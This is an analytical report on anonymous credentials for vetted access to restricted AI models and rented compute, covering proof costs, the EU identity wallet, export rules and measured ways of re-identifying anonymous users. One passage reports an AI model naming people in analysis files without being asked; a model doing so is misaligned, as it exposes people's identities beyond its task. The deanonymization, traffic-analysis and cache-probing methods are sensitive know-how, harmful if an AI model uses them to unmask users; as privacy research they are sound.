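The 143-millisecond figure for zk-creds applies only when the software has stored part of the proof from an earlier visit. That part shows that the holder's credential is on a public list of issued credentials. When new entries change the holder's section of the list, the software has to redo that part of the proof, and the total time rises to 602 milliseconds.

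### The delay for someone using a model

A chatbot often takes a second or more to start answering, and a model that reasons at length or works as an agent can take minutes, so one extra second at the start of a session would hardly bother anyone. If the vaccine laboratory's nine staff each opened five sessions a day, their devices would together spend less than a minute a day on Longfellow proofs.

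If every request needed a separate proof, an agent that called a model 10,000 times in a day would need three and a quarter hours of proving time on the phone. It would make more sense to prove the facts once and then collect a supply of lightweight tokens. Cloudflare's post *Anonymous credentials* puts the traffic for issuing one ordinary blind-signed token at about half a kilobyte, so issuing 10,000 would take about 5 MB.

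Checking proofs also uses the provider's processors and bandwidth. Longfellow took 0.52 seconds to verify a proof on a desktop processor. If each check occupies one processor for that long, a million checks an hour would keep about 144 processors busy, and customers would upload roughly 290 GB of proofs. A version of zk-creds designed for busy servers can check 1.8 proofs per millisecond on one processor core, or a million in about nine minutes, but the customer's computer would then need about 0.6 seconds to produce each proof.

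Frigo and shelat (2025) defend the opposite choice in *ZK Credentials from ECDSA*. They assume the website has much more computing power than the phone, so they accept bigger proofs and slower verification to reduce the phone's work. They aimed for about 1 MB of code and data and less than half a gigabyte of memory. A company that runs AI models has plenty of processors, and checking one proof per session would probably take little computation compared with generating the answers.

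### What the laboratory timings leave out

The biggest omission in Crescent's published times is the check that the credential is on the right device. To prevent copying, wallets tie each credential to a secret key inside a protected chip in the phone, called a secure element. The process works like this:

1. The issuer includes the chip's public key among the signed attributes.
2. At each visit, the provider sends a random number and the chip signs it.
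3. The phone's main processor proves that the chip's signature is valid under the key in the credential, without revealing the key or the issuer's signature.

According to eid-privacy, this step takes Crescent from tens of milliseconds to about a second per showing. Longfellow's 1.17 seconds already includes it.

Neither includes a revocation check. eid-privacy mistakenly lists one as part of the 1.17 seconds, but Frigo and shelat leave revocation benchmarks to future work. Herbke and colleagues timed a hidden revocation check at 2.3 seconds on an iPhone 13 Pro. Adding that to Longfellow's proving and verification times gives about four seconds, although the tests used different phones and a combined system might share some of the work.

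Download size and memory use can matter more than speed on a cheap phone. Crescent's preparation step for a mobile licence needs a 1.1 GB file of public parameters. Frigo and shelat say that zk-creds uses up to 800 MB of memory. Crescent and zk-creds also both need a type of set-up ceremony that Longfellow avoids. The times exclude steps outside the proof, such as opening the wallet, confirming with a fingerprint, and uploading 300 KB over a slow connection.

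Benchmarks also don't show whether the software is secure. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed Longfellow and found high-severity problems, which Google corrected. Crescent had no outside audit when eid-privacy compared the two in November 2025, and Paquin and colleagues had not yet formally analysed the whole system. eid-privacy rates Longfellow as safe against quantum computers, but this is true only of the proof. A large enough quantum computer could still forge the ECDSA signature on the licence.

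Some researchers are now building the missing parts together. eid-privacy's *Proof-of-Concept for ZKPs* (2026) describes two prototypes, one using BBS and one using Noir, a general-purpose proof language. The work covered the device check, the issuer's signature, comparisons between attributes, and proof that the credential is still valid. That is much closer to what the vaccine laboratory would need, though the laboratory would also have to prove facts about its owners and its quota.

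### Anonymous tokens on the web and in Apple's AI service

Privacy Pass already runs on ordinary websites. It often splits the issuer's work between an attester, which checks that a user qualifies for tokens, and an issuer, which only signs them. Cloudflare suggests that an AI company could act as attester for its customers' agents and allow each customer, say, 100 tokens an hour. If the company allowed too many, the issuer could stop trusting it.

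In 2022, Apple built a form of Privacy Pass called Private Access Tokens into its phones and computers. The tokens let people skip some of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. As the attester, Apple checks the device and its account, and an outside company such as Cloudflare or Fastly signs the token. The website's operator can tell that the visitor has a genuine Apple device with an account in good standing, but not which device it is.

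A huge number of devices can use these tokens, but this is a poor measure of how many people do, because phones send tokens in the background and only to websites that request them. The signatures are unlinkable, but a website can still recognise a visitor by a login or by distinctive features of their browser.

Apple also uses blind signatures for access to AI. Its Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, runs AI requests that are too demanding for the phone. Apple checks that the user and device are eligible and issues single-use credentials with blind RSA signatures. The phone attaches one to each request and sends it through another company's relay, which hides the phone's network address from Apple.

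In this arrangement, Apple both issues the credentials and provides the service, but it can't match a credential it receives to one it issued. Apple also designed the servers so that its staff can't read the requests. It therefore has little information for detecting misuse. It may be able to accept this because its models write summaries and edit text for the general public. A company offering a restricted biology model would have more reason to want a record of use.

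Apple's system is good evidence that blind tokens work for a mass-market AI service. It is much weaker evidence about customer vetting, because the credential, like any blind token, proves only that its holder may use the service.

### Proofs of age

Google began adding zero-knowledge age proofs to Google Wallet in 2025, using Longfellow. The proofs can be based on a driving licence issued by a US state or an ID pass that Google creates from a passport. Paquin and colleagues counted eleven US states that issued mobile licences in late 2024 and fourteen more that were working on them. These counts don't measure how many people have used such a document for an anonymous proof.

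The proof hides the licence's signature and the phone's key, so a website can't use them to link two visits, even with the state's help. This protection applies only when the website asks for a zero-knowledge proof instead of the ordinary disclosure with salted hashes.

The European Commission published an age-verification app in July 2025 for EU countries to adapt, and Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Spain were the first to test it. A national ID system or another approved issuer confirms the user's age, and the app tells websites only that the user is old enough. The first version used batches of single-use proofs, which an issuer and a website can still trace if they work together. Zero-knowledge proofs were planned for later. Because only a few countries are piloting the app, it is a limited test of what happens when millions of people depend on it.

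### The EU wallet's design and its critics

The EU Digital Identity Wallet is a much larger project. Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) describes it as a phone app where residents and businesses can keep identity cards, driving licences, disability certificates and education records. It will be optional for users. Governments and other approved bodies will issue the documents, and users will choose which attributes to show.

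The first version uses salted hashes with ECDSA signatures and relies on batches of one-time credentials. Frigo and shelat note that this can mean issuing thousands of mobile documents to each person.

In 2024 a group of cryptographers told the wallet's designers that batches were not enough. The EU law behind the wallet requires that issuers be unable to track what people do with their documents, but with batches an issuer can still do this if a website helps. Lehmann's summary of the criticism lists protection against this kind of collusion as "impossible" with ECDSA and batches. The group recommended anonymous credentials such as BBS instead. The law originally required techniques that ensure "unlikeability", which a correction in April 2025 changed to "unlinkability".

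Lehmann gives two reasons why the wallet did not adopt anonymous credentials from the start. First, for regulated uses such as national IDs, every cryptographic method must be on a list approved by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which means it needs a finished standard. The international standards body ISO published a standard for anonymous signatures in 2013, but its version of BBS handles only one attribute. Second, national IDs need the highest level of assurance, which requires a key inside a secure element, and the secure elements in today's phones can't do the calculations that BBS normally uses.

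*Integrating an Anonymous-Credential-based Solution to Hardware* (2024), a follow-up paper by the same cryptographers, addresses the hardware problem. It points out that earlier attempts to issue digital IDs failed mainly because people didn't buy the necessary hardware. Many people now own a phone with a suitable chip, but passkeys, the common system for using it, support only ECDSA. Requiring everyone to replace their phone would repeat the mistake of relying on people to buy new hardware.

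There are now two main ways around this. The first leaves the whole ECDSA system in place and hides it inside a general-purpose proof, as Longfellow does. The second changes only the issuer. The government signs a BBS credential that includes the phone's ordinary public key as a hidden attribute, and the phone proves that its chip signed the provider's random number with the matching key. This takes many small Schnorr-type proofs, but the phone doesn't have to prove anything about hashing a long document. *Device Binding for Anonymous Credentials on Legacy Phones* (Celi, Lehmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem, and its June revision made the Schnorr-type method more efficient.

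Frigo and shelat spoke informally with organisations that issue credentials and concluded that they were unwilling or unable to replace signing hardware that supports only RSA and ECDSA. Lehmann, by contrast, argues that an issuer's hardware is essentially a secure server, which is far easier to update than a chip in millions of phones. Frigo and shelat may well be right about a national driving licence agency. A new biosafety body with 400 customers has no existing system to replace, so it could use BBS from the start.

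Lehmann also considers the general-purpose proofs very complex, which makes them harder to secure, standardise and certify. BBS has about twenty years of research behind it. However, Longfellow already runs on ordinary phones and has had an outside security review, which are important advantages when a government wants a system soon.

The design has moved towards its critics' position since 2024, but mainly in specifications and plans. Technical specifications now cover both approaches, the European standards body ETSI is working on standards for them, and the wallet's planners are considering both for a second version. The first version still uses one-time credentials, so it still has the weakness.

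The second version may still lack features an AI provider wants. The basic proof covers selective disclosure and the device check. Scoped pseudonyms, comparisons such as "class 2 or above" and hiding which issuer signed are extras, and Lehmann asks whether each will need its own standard. The EU's stated requirements for the proofs are very vague, so the designers have to guess what people will need later. A quota shared between cloud companies is unlikely to be a priority for them.

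### The wallet's rollout

EU countries have until 24 December 2026 to provide a wallet. In September, Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026) reported that only three of the 27 had done so. On 2 December, Daily Baltic reported that Gatis Ozols, a senior Latvian digital policy official, expected practically no country to meet the deadline. His assessment may be harsher than Euronews' count because the Commission is still working out the certification requirements, so a country can have a working app that nobody can certify yet. Latvia is still arranging to buy the development work.

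The delay gives the designers more time, but they may not use it to improve privacy. Digital rights groups warn that the safeguards aren't ready and that the wallet could make Europeans easier to track (Euronews, *One wallet, 27 systems*, 2026).

The wallet could eventually carry the vaccine laboratory's signed licence as well as its director's identity card. An AI provider that wants real unlinkability can't get it from the wallet this month in any country that uses the standard first version.

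### The closest precedent, in DNA synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order face much the same problem as providers of biology models. Some legitimate laboratories need dangerous sequences that a few other customers could misuse. SecureDNA, a free screening system, checks orders against a database of hazards and lets approved researchers order sequences it would otherwise block.

An authorised person, such as an institution's biosafety officer, signs an exemption certificate that lists the organisms a researcher may order. The researcher submits the certificate with the order and confirms the request with a registered security device. If a hazardous sequence in the order belongs to a listed organism, the screening system allows it.

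SecureDNA encrypts the DNA sequences a customer orders so that its database servers can check them without learning what they are, but it does not hide the customer's identity. The certificate contains the researcher's name and contact details, and the DNA company needs a delivery address anyway.

The exemption certificate is still a useful model for the vaccine laboratory. Someone close to the work decides whether to grant it, and it covers particular organisms rather than the holder's general trustworthiness. An AI company has nothing to deliver, so it could accept a similar permission that doesn't name the holder. But an exemption for one rare virus can shrink the anonymity set to a single laboratory. Broader categories, such as "respiratory viruses", would reduce this risk but give each laboratory access to more than it needs.

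### Whether any AI company accepts such a credential

No major AI company or cloud provider is publicly known to accept an anonymous credential as proof that someone has vetted a customer. OpenAI and Anthropic still refuse even ordinary digital IDs for their identity checks. Anthropic does accept an "over 18" result from Yoti, but that result is attached to an account. Apple accepts unlinkable credentials, but it has not vetted the people who use them in any comparable way.

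Proving time does not explain this gap, since a one-second wait is tolerable and blind tokens take far less time. An AI company could copy Apple's arrangement for customers it has already vetted, without waiting for the EU wallet or a new phone chip. It would have to accept that it could no longer link sessions to detect misuse.

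## Experiments that re-identify anonymous users

Even when a credential hides its holder perfectly, the rest of the session can identify them. The provider still reads the user's questions, someone on the network can watch the encrypted traffic, and the facts in the proof may fit only one customer. Researchers have measured several of these leaks, mostly in 2026, while others are plausible but unmeasured.

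### Matching questions to a named history

If the vaccine laboratory uses a model under its own name for six months and then switches to an anonymous credential, the provider can compare the new conversations with the old ones it still has.

*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of comparison on more than 175,000 real conversations from over 25,000 users. Most came from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI's models. About 4,000 came from SWE-Chat, in which 146 developers work with coding agents. The team removed usernames, repository names, file paths and web addresses from the coding conversations.

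The researchers treated the most recent quarter of each collection as anonymous and the earlier conversations as the provider's named files. An embedding model converted each conversation into a list of 3,072 numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. In the simplest attack, software finds the named conversation whose list is closest to the anonymous one's and labels them as the work of the same person. If the match is too weak, it reports that the author isn't in the files.

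Two rates measure the attack's accuracy. The detection and identification rate is the share of users with a named history whom the attack correctly identifies as the author of at least one anonymous conversation. The false acceptance rate is the share of users without a named history for whom the attack attributes at least one anonymous conversation to someone else. A stricter threshold lowers both rates.

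At a false acceptance rate of 10%, the embedding attacks identified 50–75% of the coding-agent users and up to about 10% of the WildChat users. Random guessing identified at most 5% and 1%, respectively.

A user counts as identified after a single correct match, so the risk grows with each conversation. If each conversation independently had a 5% chance of a correct match, a user with twenty anonymous conversations would have a 64% chance of being identified. The coding-agent users had about 27 conversations each in the whole collection, compared with seven for WildChat users. They probably also returned to the same projects, which makes their conversations resemble each other. The vaccine laboratory is more like them than like a typical WildChat user, because its nine staff ask about the same virus every week.

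The provider can also group anonymous conversations by author without knowing any names. Suppose a customer has ten conversations, and the software puts five of them in a group with four from other people. Five of the nine conversations in the group are the customer's (a precision of 0.56), and the group contains half of the customer's conversations (a recall of 0.5). Together these give a combined score of 0.53. The best grouping methods in the study scored roughly 0.4 to 0.6, while crude baselines, such as putting every conversation in one group, scored 0.1 to 0.3.

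### Limits of the matching study

The 50–75% figure comes from only about 30 known users. With so few, a measured rate of 60% could be off by about 18 percentage points in either direction by chance. The WildChat tests had between 500 and 1,500 known users, so their lower rate is more precise.

The figure also applies to a provider with recent named histories. The attacks generally did worse, though still much better than guessing, when the named conversations were older and a quarter or half of the collection separated them from the anonymous ones. A customer who never had a named account can't appear in the named histories.

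False matches matter more when the provider has no named history for most of its anonymous users. Suppose 1,000 people use an anonymous service and the provider has named histories for 30 of them. At a 60% identification rate, it correctly names 18 of the 30. At a 10% false acceptance rate, it also gives the wrong name to 97 of the other 970, so its list of matches is poor evidence against anyone on it. If most of the 400 credentialed laboratories had ordinary accounts before, the provider would have few unknown users to misidentify, although it could still confuse one known laboratory with another.

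Pham and colleagues assume that customers connect through a trusted relay that removes network addresses and timing. In practice, the provider might also have those clues. The researchers themselves decided which WildChat conversations came from the same person by using a scrambled network address and two details that a browser sends with each request.

### Search agents that need no history

An attacker without named conversations can search the public web instead. Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, with identifying details partly removed, and researchers often use them to test re-identification methods. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used AI agents to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, which in some cases uniquely identified the scientist.

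Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, named nine of 33 scientists in the same collection, with two apparent errors. They also took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and asked an agent to identify the users. It correctly identified 226 and named the wrong person for 25. Each search cost between $1 and $4, so trying all 400 biosafety credential holders would cost at most $1,600. However, people who publish their LinkedIn profile are easier to find than people who are trying to hide.

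Most interviewees were harder to identify than the scientists. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, checked all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Because nobody outside Anthropic has the true names, they also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people with public web pages. The five best of 15 model configurations named 47–48% of these people. Three of the models named 15–28% without searching the web, using only what they had learned in training. Scientists who describe unpublished work that resembles their earlier papers are close to the worst case for anonymity, and the vaccine laboratory fits this description well.

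A long history under one pseudonym also puts a user's anonymity at risk. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) studied the search logs that AOL released in 2006, which grouped each user's searches under a number. They picked 40 histories that kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, and an agent identified ten people whom the researchers could confirm. Ten in 40 is not a general success rate, because the researchers chose promising cases. But the logs closely resemble the records that would build up under a pseudonym that lasts as long as the credential.

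In a separate benchmark, Ko and colleagues gave agents ordinary analysis tasks in which the files contained clues to a person's identity. One model, Claude 4.5, named the right person in 16 of 20 cases without being asked. A provider that uses an AI agent to investigate a suspicious anonymous conversation could therefore learn the customer's name unintentionally.

### Rewriting the questions

Customers can try to disguise their text before sending it. Pham and colleagues tested two tools for this. One rewrites everything in the same formal style, and the other, the Open Anonymity Project's scrubber, replaces names with placeholders and smooths out unusual phrasing. Neither much changed how many users the attack identified. A third method, which adds a misleading message about a random topic, made grouping harder but barely reduced identification, and a provider could learn to spot it.

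The scrubber kept almost all of the meaning, which another model rated above 4.7 out of 5 on average. That may be why it failed, since the embedding captures meaning as well as style. A much harsher method replaced words one by one with random alternatives. This made the coding conversations unintelligible, but the attack still identified around 40–50% of users.

*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tests a defense on 53 of Anthropic's interviews that were known to be identifiable. After ordinary redaction of names and similar details, web-searching agents still identified 26 to 40 of the speakers, depending on the agent. The team's system, AURA, finds the details that could lead a searcher to the person and rewrites only those passages. With AURA, the agents identified between zero and seven speakers, and the interviews kept 72–76% of their information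 on the team's main measure.

AURA protects against someone who searches the web, but the team did not test it against a provider that can compare old conversations. It also suits interviews better than questions to a model. A researcher studying interviews can often do without the name of a speaker's project, but a model can't analyse the vaccine laboratory's sequence if the laboratory replaces it with a vaguer description.

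### Watching encrypted traffic

The laboratory's internet provider already knows who the customer is and wants to know what they are asking. An anonymous credential doesn't stop the provider from finding out, because it only hides the customer's identity from the company receiving the questions.

Models usually send an answer in small pieces as they write it. Encryption hides the words but leaves the size and timing of each piece visible. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) asked 28 models 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and thousands of unrelated questions. They then trained software to recognise the topic from the encrypted traffic. For 17 models, they estimated that an observer could pick out at least 5–20% of the money-laundering conversations with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 was on that topic. They projected this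 from a much smaller test, and real traffic is messier.

OpenAI and Microsoft responded by adding random padding to each piece. In a test of one Microsoft-hosted model, padding lowered the software's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. The researchers think that is probably enough to make current attacks impractical, but not to rule out better ones.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, sorted traffic into six kinds of request, such as summarising or writing code, with 77% accuracy, compared with 17% for guessing. They used only 60 different prompts and small models on their own server, and gave their software the six possible answers in advance.

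AI agents can reveal more about their users because they visit websites and use tools. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes a way to infer a user's occupation from the agents they appear to use. *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents* (2025) describes a way to reconstruct hidden prompts from the sequence of websites an agent contacts. If the vaccine laboratory's agent looks up the same virus in five databases, an observer may be able to infer what the prompt was about without seeing it.

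### Caches shared between customers

Providers save computing time by storing the results of processing the beginning of a prompt. If a later prompt starts with the same text, the answer comes faster and costs less, and the provider may report how much stored text it used. Another customer can use these signs to check whether someone recently sent a particular document.

*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) reported caching at eight of 17 providers, and seven of those eight shared a cache between all users. Providers have since separated their customers' caches, but relays can undo this. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) found no sharing between accounts at three providers when he connected directly. All three showed some sharing when he connected through OpenRouter, which Open Anonymity's stations also use, because OpenRouter's customers reach the provider through the same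 account. Groq reported stored text from the other account in every test, while OpenAI did in 4.8%.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, later found the problem in 12 of the 28 OpenRouter model listings they tested. On one route, they could also recover a short planted text piece by piece. An ordinary check requires the attacker to already have a long, exact copy of the beginning of the prompt, and a match shows that someone sent it but does not identify the sender. A rival with a leaked copy of the laboratory's protocol could still learn that somebody is using it.

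Sun and colleagues recommend a separate cache for each customer, with a label derived from the customer's identity. For an anonymous customer, a permanent label would be another pseudonym that links every visit. The relay could create a new label for each session, but the customer would then lose the savings from reusing private text across sessions.

### Claims without measurements

In the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's usage credits, the former Hugging Face engineer supported the warning about answer lengths and delays with two examples. The first was an attack on Tor that matched traffic entering and leaving the network with about 96% accuracy. The second was a flaw, since fixed, that revealed whether two requests began with the same text. Both are real results about related problems, but neither measures how often a provider could recognise the same customer a week later from lengths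 and delays alone.

The discussion also includes no test of how many customers someone could expose by matching a blockchain deposit to the first request a few minutes later, though it is easy to see how this would work when there are few deposits. No experiment is needed for customers who pay with a card in their own name or connect directly from the laboratory's network address, because the provider or payment company can read the record.

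### How disclosed facts shrink the crowd

Lermen and colleagues cite Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Credentials can create the same problem by revealing several facts that each look harmless alone.

Suppose 10,000 customers hold a credential, spread evenly over 50 countries, 10 licence classes and 12 issue months.

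| What the customer shows | Holders who fit |
|---|---|
| A valid credential | 10,000 |
| The country | 200 |
| The country and licence class | 20 |
| The country, licence class and issue month | 1.7 on average |
| A country among the 45 the provider serves, and class 2 or above | 8,100 |

The 1.7 is the average number of holders per combination, from dividing 10,000 holders by 6,000 combinations. If combinations were assigned at random, about 19% of holders would have one that nobody else shared. Real holders are spread less evenly, so someone in a country with twelve holders would almost certainly have a unique combination, while someone in a very large country might still share theirs.

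The last row protects privacy much better and may give the provider all the information it needs. It requires a proof about a range or a list, so plain salted hashes are usually not enough. The customer also has to hide the exact issue date and prove only that the credential is still valid.

The provider can then combine the proof with the text of the laboratory's questions. If one in a hundred of the 8,100 holders works on the virus in those questions, 81 candidates remain. A few more details about methods or equipment could narrow them to one.

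### The largest buyers of computing power

An order can identify an anonymous customer even if the customer's proof reveals nothing. Suppose 10,000 companies hold the compute licence sketched earlier, but only eight of them could afford to rent 50,000 chips. If an anonymous customer orders that many, the cloud company knows the customer is one of those eight. If only two of the eight have no data centre of their own, the customer is probably one of those two, and the announcement of a new model a few months later could reveal which.

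The shared register would also reveal a large job to every cloud company that reads it. At 100 chip-hours per unit, 50,000 chips use 12,000 units a day, so these companies would see the entries pile up, although they couldn't tell which company the entries belonged to. The clouds could publish their entries in delayed batches to hide the start of a job from each other, but the delay would make it easier to spend the same unit twice.

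The buyer could split its order into hundreds of small ones, which might work for unrelated jobs. A single large training run is harder to disguise because its chips constantly exchange data, and a cloud company can see which of its machines are exchanging data with each other. The buyer might spread the run over several companies, but the connections between the parts would be slower.

The number eight is made up. The true number depends on the size of the order and changes as chips get cheaper. But better cryptography can't add more buyers, so the largest developers would have to rely on the cloud company to keep their plans confidential.

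### Lending, resale and device binding

All of this assumes that the holder is the one using the credential. People already resell ordinary API accounts, and anonymous credentials are safer to resell because nothing in the proof identifies the seller if the buyer misuses the model.

A quota limits how much access a customer can sell to others. A deposit like the one in Crapis and Buterin's design can also discourage lending, because a stranger who gets the customer's secret can take the money. But the customer can avoid that risk by keeping the secret and producing proofs on request.

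Device binding, which ties the credential to a chip in the phone, stops borrowers from copying the credential but still allows lending. The lender can leave the phone plugged in at home and let it answer the provider's challenges for paying customers elsewhere. Requiring a fingerprint for each session would make this more tedious, but a lender who is paid enough may still do it.

Binding also reduces privacy. Even if the phone hides its key inside a zero-knowledge proof, someone must confirm that the key is in a genuine chip. If the provider sees that confirmation, it may learn the phone's model, which further narrows the set of people the user could be. With binding, the laboratory would have to register a device for each of its nine staff, so the issuer would have a list of them.

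A provider could look for lending by checking whether the requests under one pseudonym seem to come from several people. It could use the same grouping methods to find a dangerous project that someone has split over several anonymous sessions. At the accuracy Pham and colleagues measured, this evidence might be enough to choose which sessions a person should review, but it would be unfair to ban anyone on this evidence alone. Providers therefore have a legitimate safety reason to build tools that weaken their customers' anonymity.

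### Hiding payment and hiding content as separate layers

In the Crapis and Buterin discussion, one critic of the usage credits wrote that hiding a customer's identity achieves little if the prompts are not protected. Another participant replied that the credits hide who paid, other tools can hide the text, and neither is sufficient alone. The participant added that people still use encrypted web connections even though websites can recognise their browsers in other ways.

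PayPerQ, which resells access to AI models, sells an "Anon" tier that hides the customer's account and a stronger tier that also protects the text from the model provider. The company warns customers not to put secrets in prompts on the Anon tier, but says of a request on that tier that "there's no account it can be attributed to". The results of Pham and colleagues show that this claim is too optimistic for a customer who used to have a named account with the same model provider.

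The first layer is useful on its own, as the reply says. At the study's threshold, the attack failed to identify about 90% of the WildChat users who had a named history. If these users had used ordinary accounts, the provider would have known who all of them were.

But the choice of credential can change how much a provider learns when it recognises an author. If every session is unlinkable, recognising the author of one conversation exposes only that conversation. If the laboratory uses a monthly pseudonym, the same match exposes a month of its work. The 50–75% figure, which counts users with at least one match, is therefore especially relevant to pseudonyms. This is a reason to prefer shorter-lived pseudonyms for sensitive research, even though they make misuse harder to detect.

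Hiding the text from the provider would prevent the matching, but a company that offers a restricted biology model will probably insist on reading the vaccine laboratory's questions.

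## What export and cloud rules require providers to know

The law may also require a provider to know certain facts about its customers. The most important recent rule for AI computing power is a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It depends mainly on where a customer's parent company has its headquarters, whereas earlier proposals depended much more on names. An anonymous credential could include the headquarters location.

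### The first proposals for cloud checks

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require companies that rent out computing power to check their customers, as banks do. They argued that this would allow more precise control than restricting chip sales, because a cloud company can limit how much computing a customer gets and suspend the customer at any time. A chip seller can do neither after delivery. Providers would also keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

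The checks would apply only above a threshold, which the government would adjust over time to catch the development of the most advanced models. This would protect small customers without any cryptography. The vaccine laboratory, with a few dozen rented chips, would stay far below the threshold and wouldn't have to give a name under the scheme. But a large developer could open many small accounts, so the provider would need a way to tell that they belong to the same customer. A scoped pseudonym could link them if the issuer gave each corporate group only one secret.

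The US Commerce Department's proposed rule of January 2024 had no such threshold for identity checks. It would have required US companies that rent out servers and storage to identify which customers were foreign and collect each one's name, address, email address, phone number, means of payment and IP addresses. For a corporate customer, they would also have had to identify the people who controlled it or owned at least 25% of it. The companies would have had to keep these records for two years after the account closed.

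An anonymous proof could not have satisfied this rule for foreign customers, because providers had to collect their names. It might have been enough for American customers, who only had to show that they weren't foreign. Commerce could also exempt a provider that ran an approved programme against abuse. A provider could have proposed anonymous checks as part of such a programme, but Commerce could have refused.

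The proposal would separately have required providers to tell Commerce within 15 days of learning that a foreign customer might train a large model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. The report would have covered the customer's identity, the estimated amount of computation, the expected dates and the customer's security practices. An anonymous proof would defeat the purpose of the report, which is to tell the government who is about to have the model.

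In public comments, industry groups objected to the cost and breadth of the checks and warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States. Commerce had not finished the rule by January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that called for the training reports. The revocation did not remove the legal basis for the identity checks, which came from a January 2021 order.

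*US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* (Li, 2026) reported that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026. Despite the article's title, neither that vote nor the introduction of the Cloud Security Act in June 2026 obliges providers to do anything. The Commerce Department changed its existing export regulations without waiting for either bill.

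### The November 2026 rule

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers those regulations. In 2009 it concluded that they don't cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it confirmed this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley. Exporters do need a licence to send advanced chips to any country if the recipient's ultimate parent is headquartered in China, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore couldn't receive the chips without a licence, but it could rent the same chips from another company there.

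BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrows this gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre if it has "knowledge" that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those places. If a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, its owner or operator may need the licence. Centres that were already serving these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one.

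The rule applies to chips that cross a border or change hands within a foreign country, so it targets data centres outside the United States. BIS (2026) says in its press release that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that the aim is to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipments.

"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

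757 × 15,832 = 11,984,824

758 × 15,832 = 12,000,656

A data centre therefore passes the threshold at 758 H100s, or at 334 of Nvidia's later B200s, which have roughly 36,000 TPP each.

TPP measures speed, not total work. On a plain reading, renting 700 H100s for a year stays under the threshold, while renting 800 for a day exceeds it. The compute licence sketched earlier counted chip-hours per quarter, so to match this rule it would need a quota based on how many chips a company has at once.

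It is less clear whose chips count together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the threshold as an aggregate for computing provided to "companies" with the relevant headquarters, while BIS refers in its preamble to "an entity". If the vaccine laboratory had a Chinese parent and rented 32 H100s, it would use about 4% of the threshold. It would be far below the threshold if each company counts separately, but 24 laboratories of this size would exceed it if all such customers count together.

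The answer affects what anonymous customers have to reveal. If the total is combined, each customer only has to prove whether it belongs to the restricted category, and the provider adds up the chips. If each company has a separate total, the provider has to link all of that company's jobs, which requires a pseudonym. The threshold also covers "linked" data centres, which share resources and balance work as a single system, so each company would need the same pseudonym at every linked site. Morrison Foerster recommends that companies comment to BIS on the threshold and the method of adding up chips.

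### Comparing a signed proof with each clause

BIS requires data centres and chip exporters to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers. Its summary of the rule describes what they must look into but doesn't specify any document they must inspect, so a signed proof could be acceptable for at least some of the facts.

| What the provider has to find out | What a signed proof could show | What remains open |
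|---|---|---|
| Where the customer has its headquarters | The country is not on the restricted list | Whether the issuer and BIS mean the same thing by "headquarters" |
| Where the ultimate parent has its headquarters | The same, for the parent | Whether the issuer followed the chain of owners to the top |
| Any direct or indirect ownership or control from listed countries | No such owner, or a total share below a stated figure | Control through contracts or family ties |
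| Whether the computing is "to or for" a listed company, even indirectly | Very little | Who actually uses the chips |
| Whether the volume exceeds 12,000,000 TPP | The customer's category, or a pseudonym for its corporate group | The provider has to do the counting |
| Whether the work is an exempt commercial recommender system | Very little | What program the chips are running |

The facts in the first two rows determine whether anyone needs a licence, and a credential works well for proving them. The due diligence in the third row requires more information. Suppose a Dutch holding company owns 80% of the vaccine laboratory and a Chinese investor owns the other 20%. The ultimate parent is Dutch, so the laboratory can prove that its parent is not in a listed country. But BIS expects the provider to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control", which includes the investor's 20%.

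The laboratory could prove more, for example that owners from listed countries hold no more than 25% of it in total and that none of them controls it. The provider would then have to decide whether that is acceptable. This proof also reveals that the laboratory may have such an owner. If only six of the 400 credentialed laboratories have one, and the others can all prove that they have none, the laboratory's anonymity set shrinks from 400 to six.

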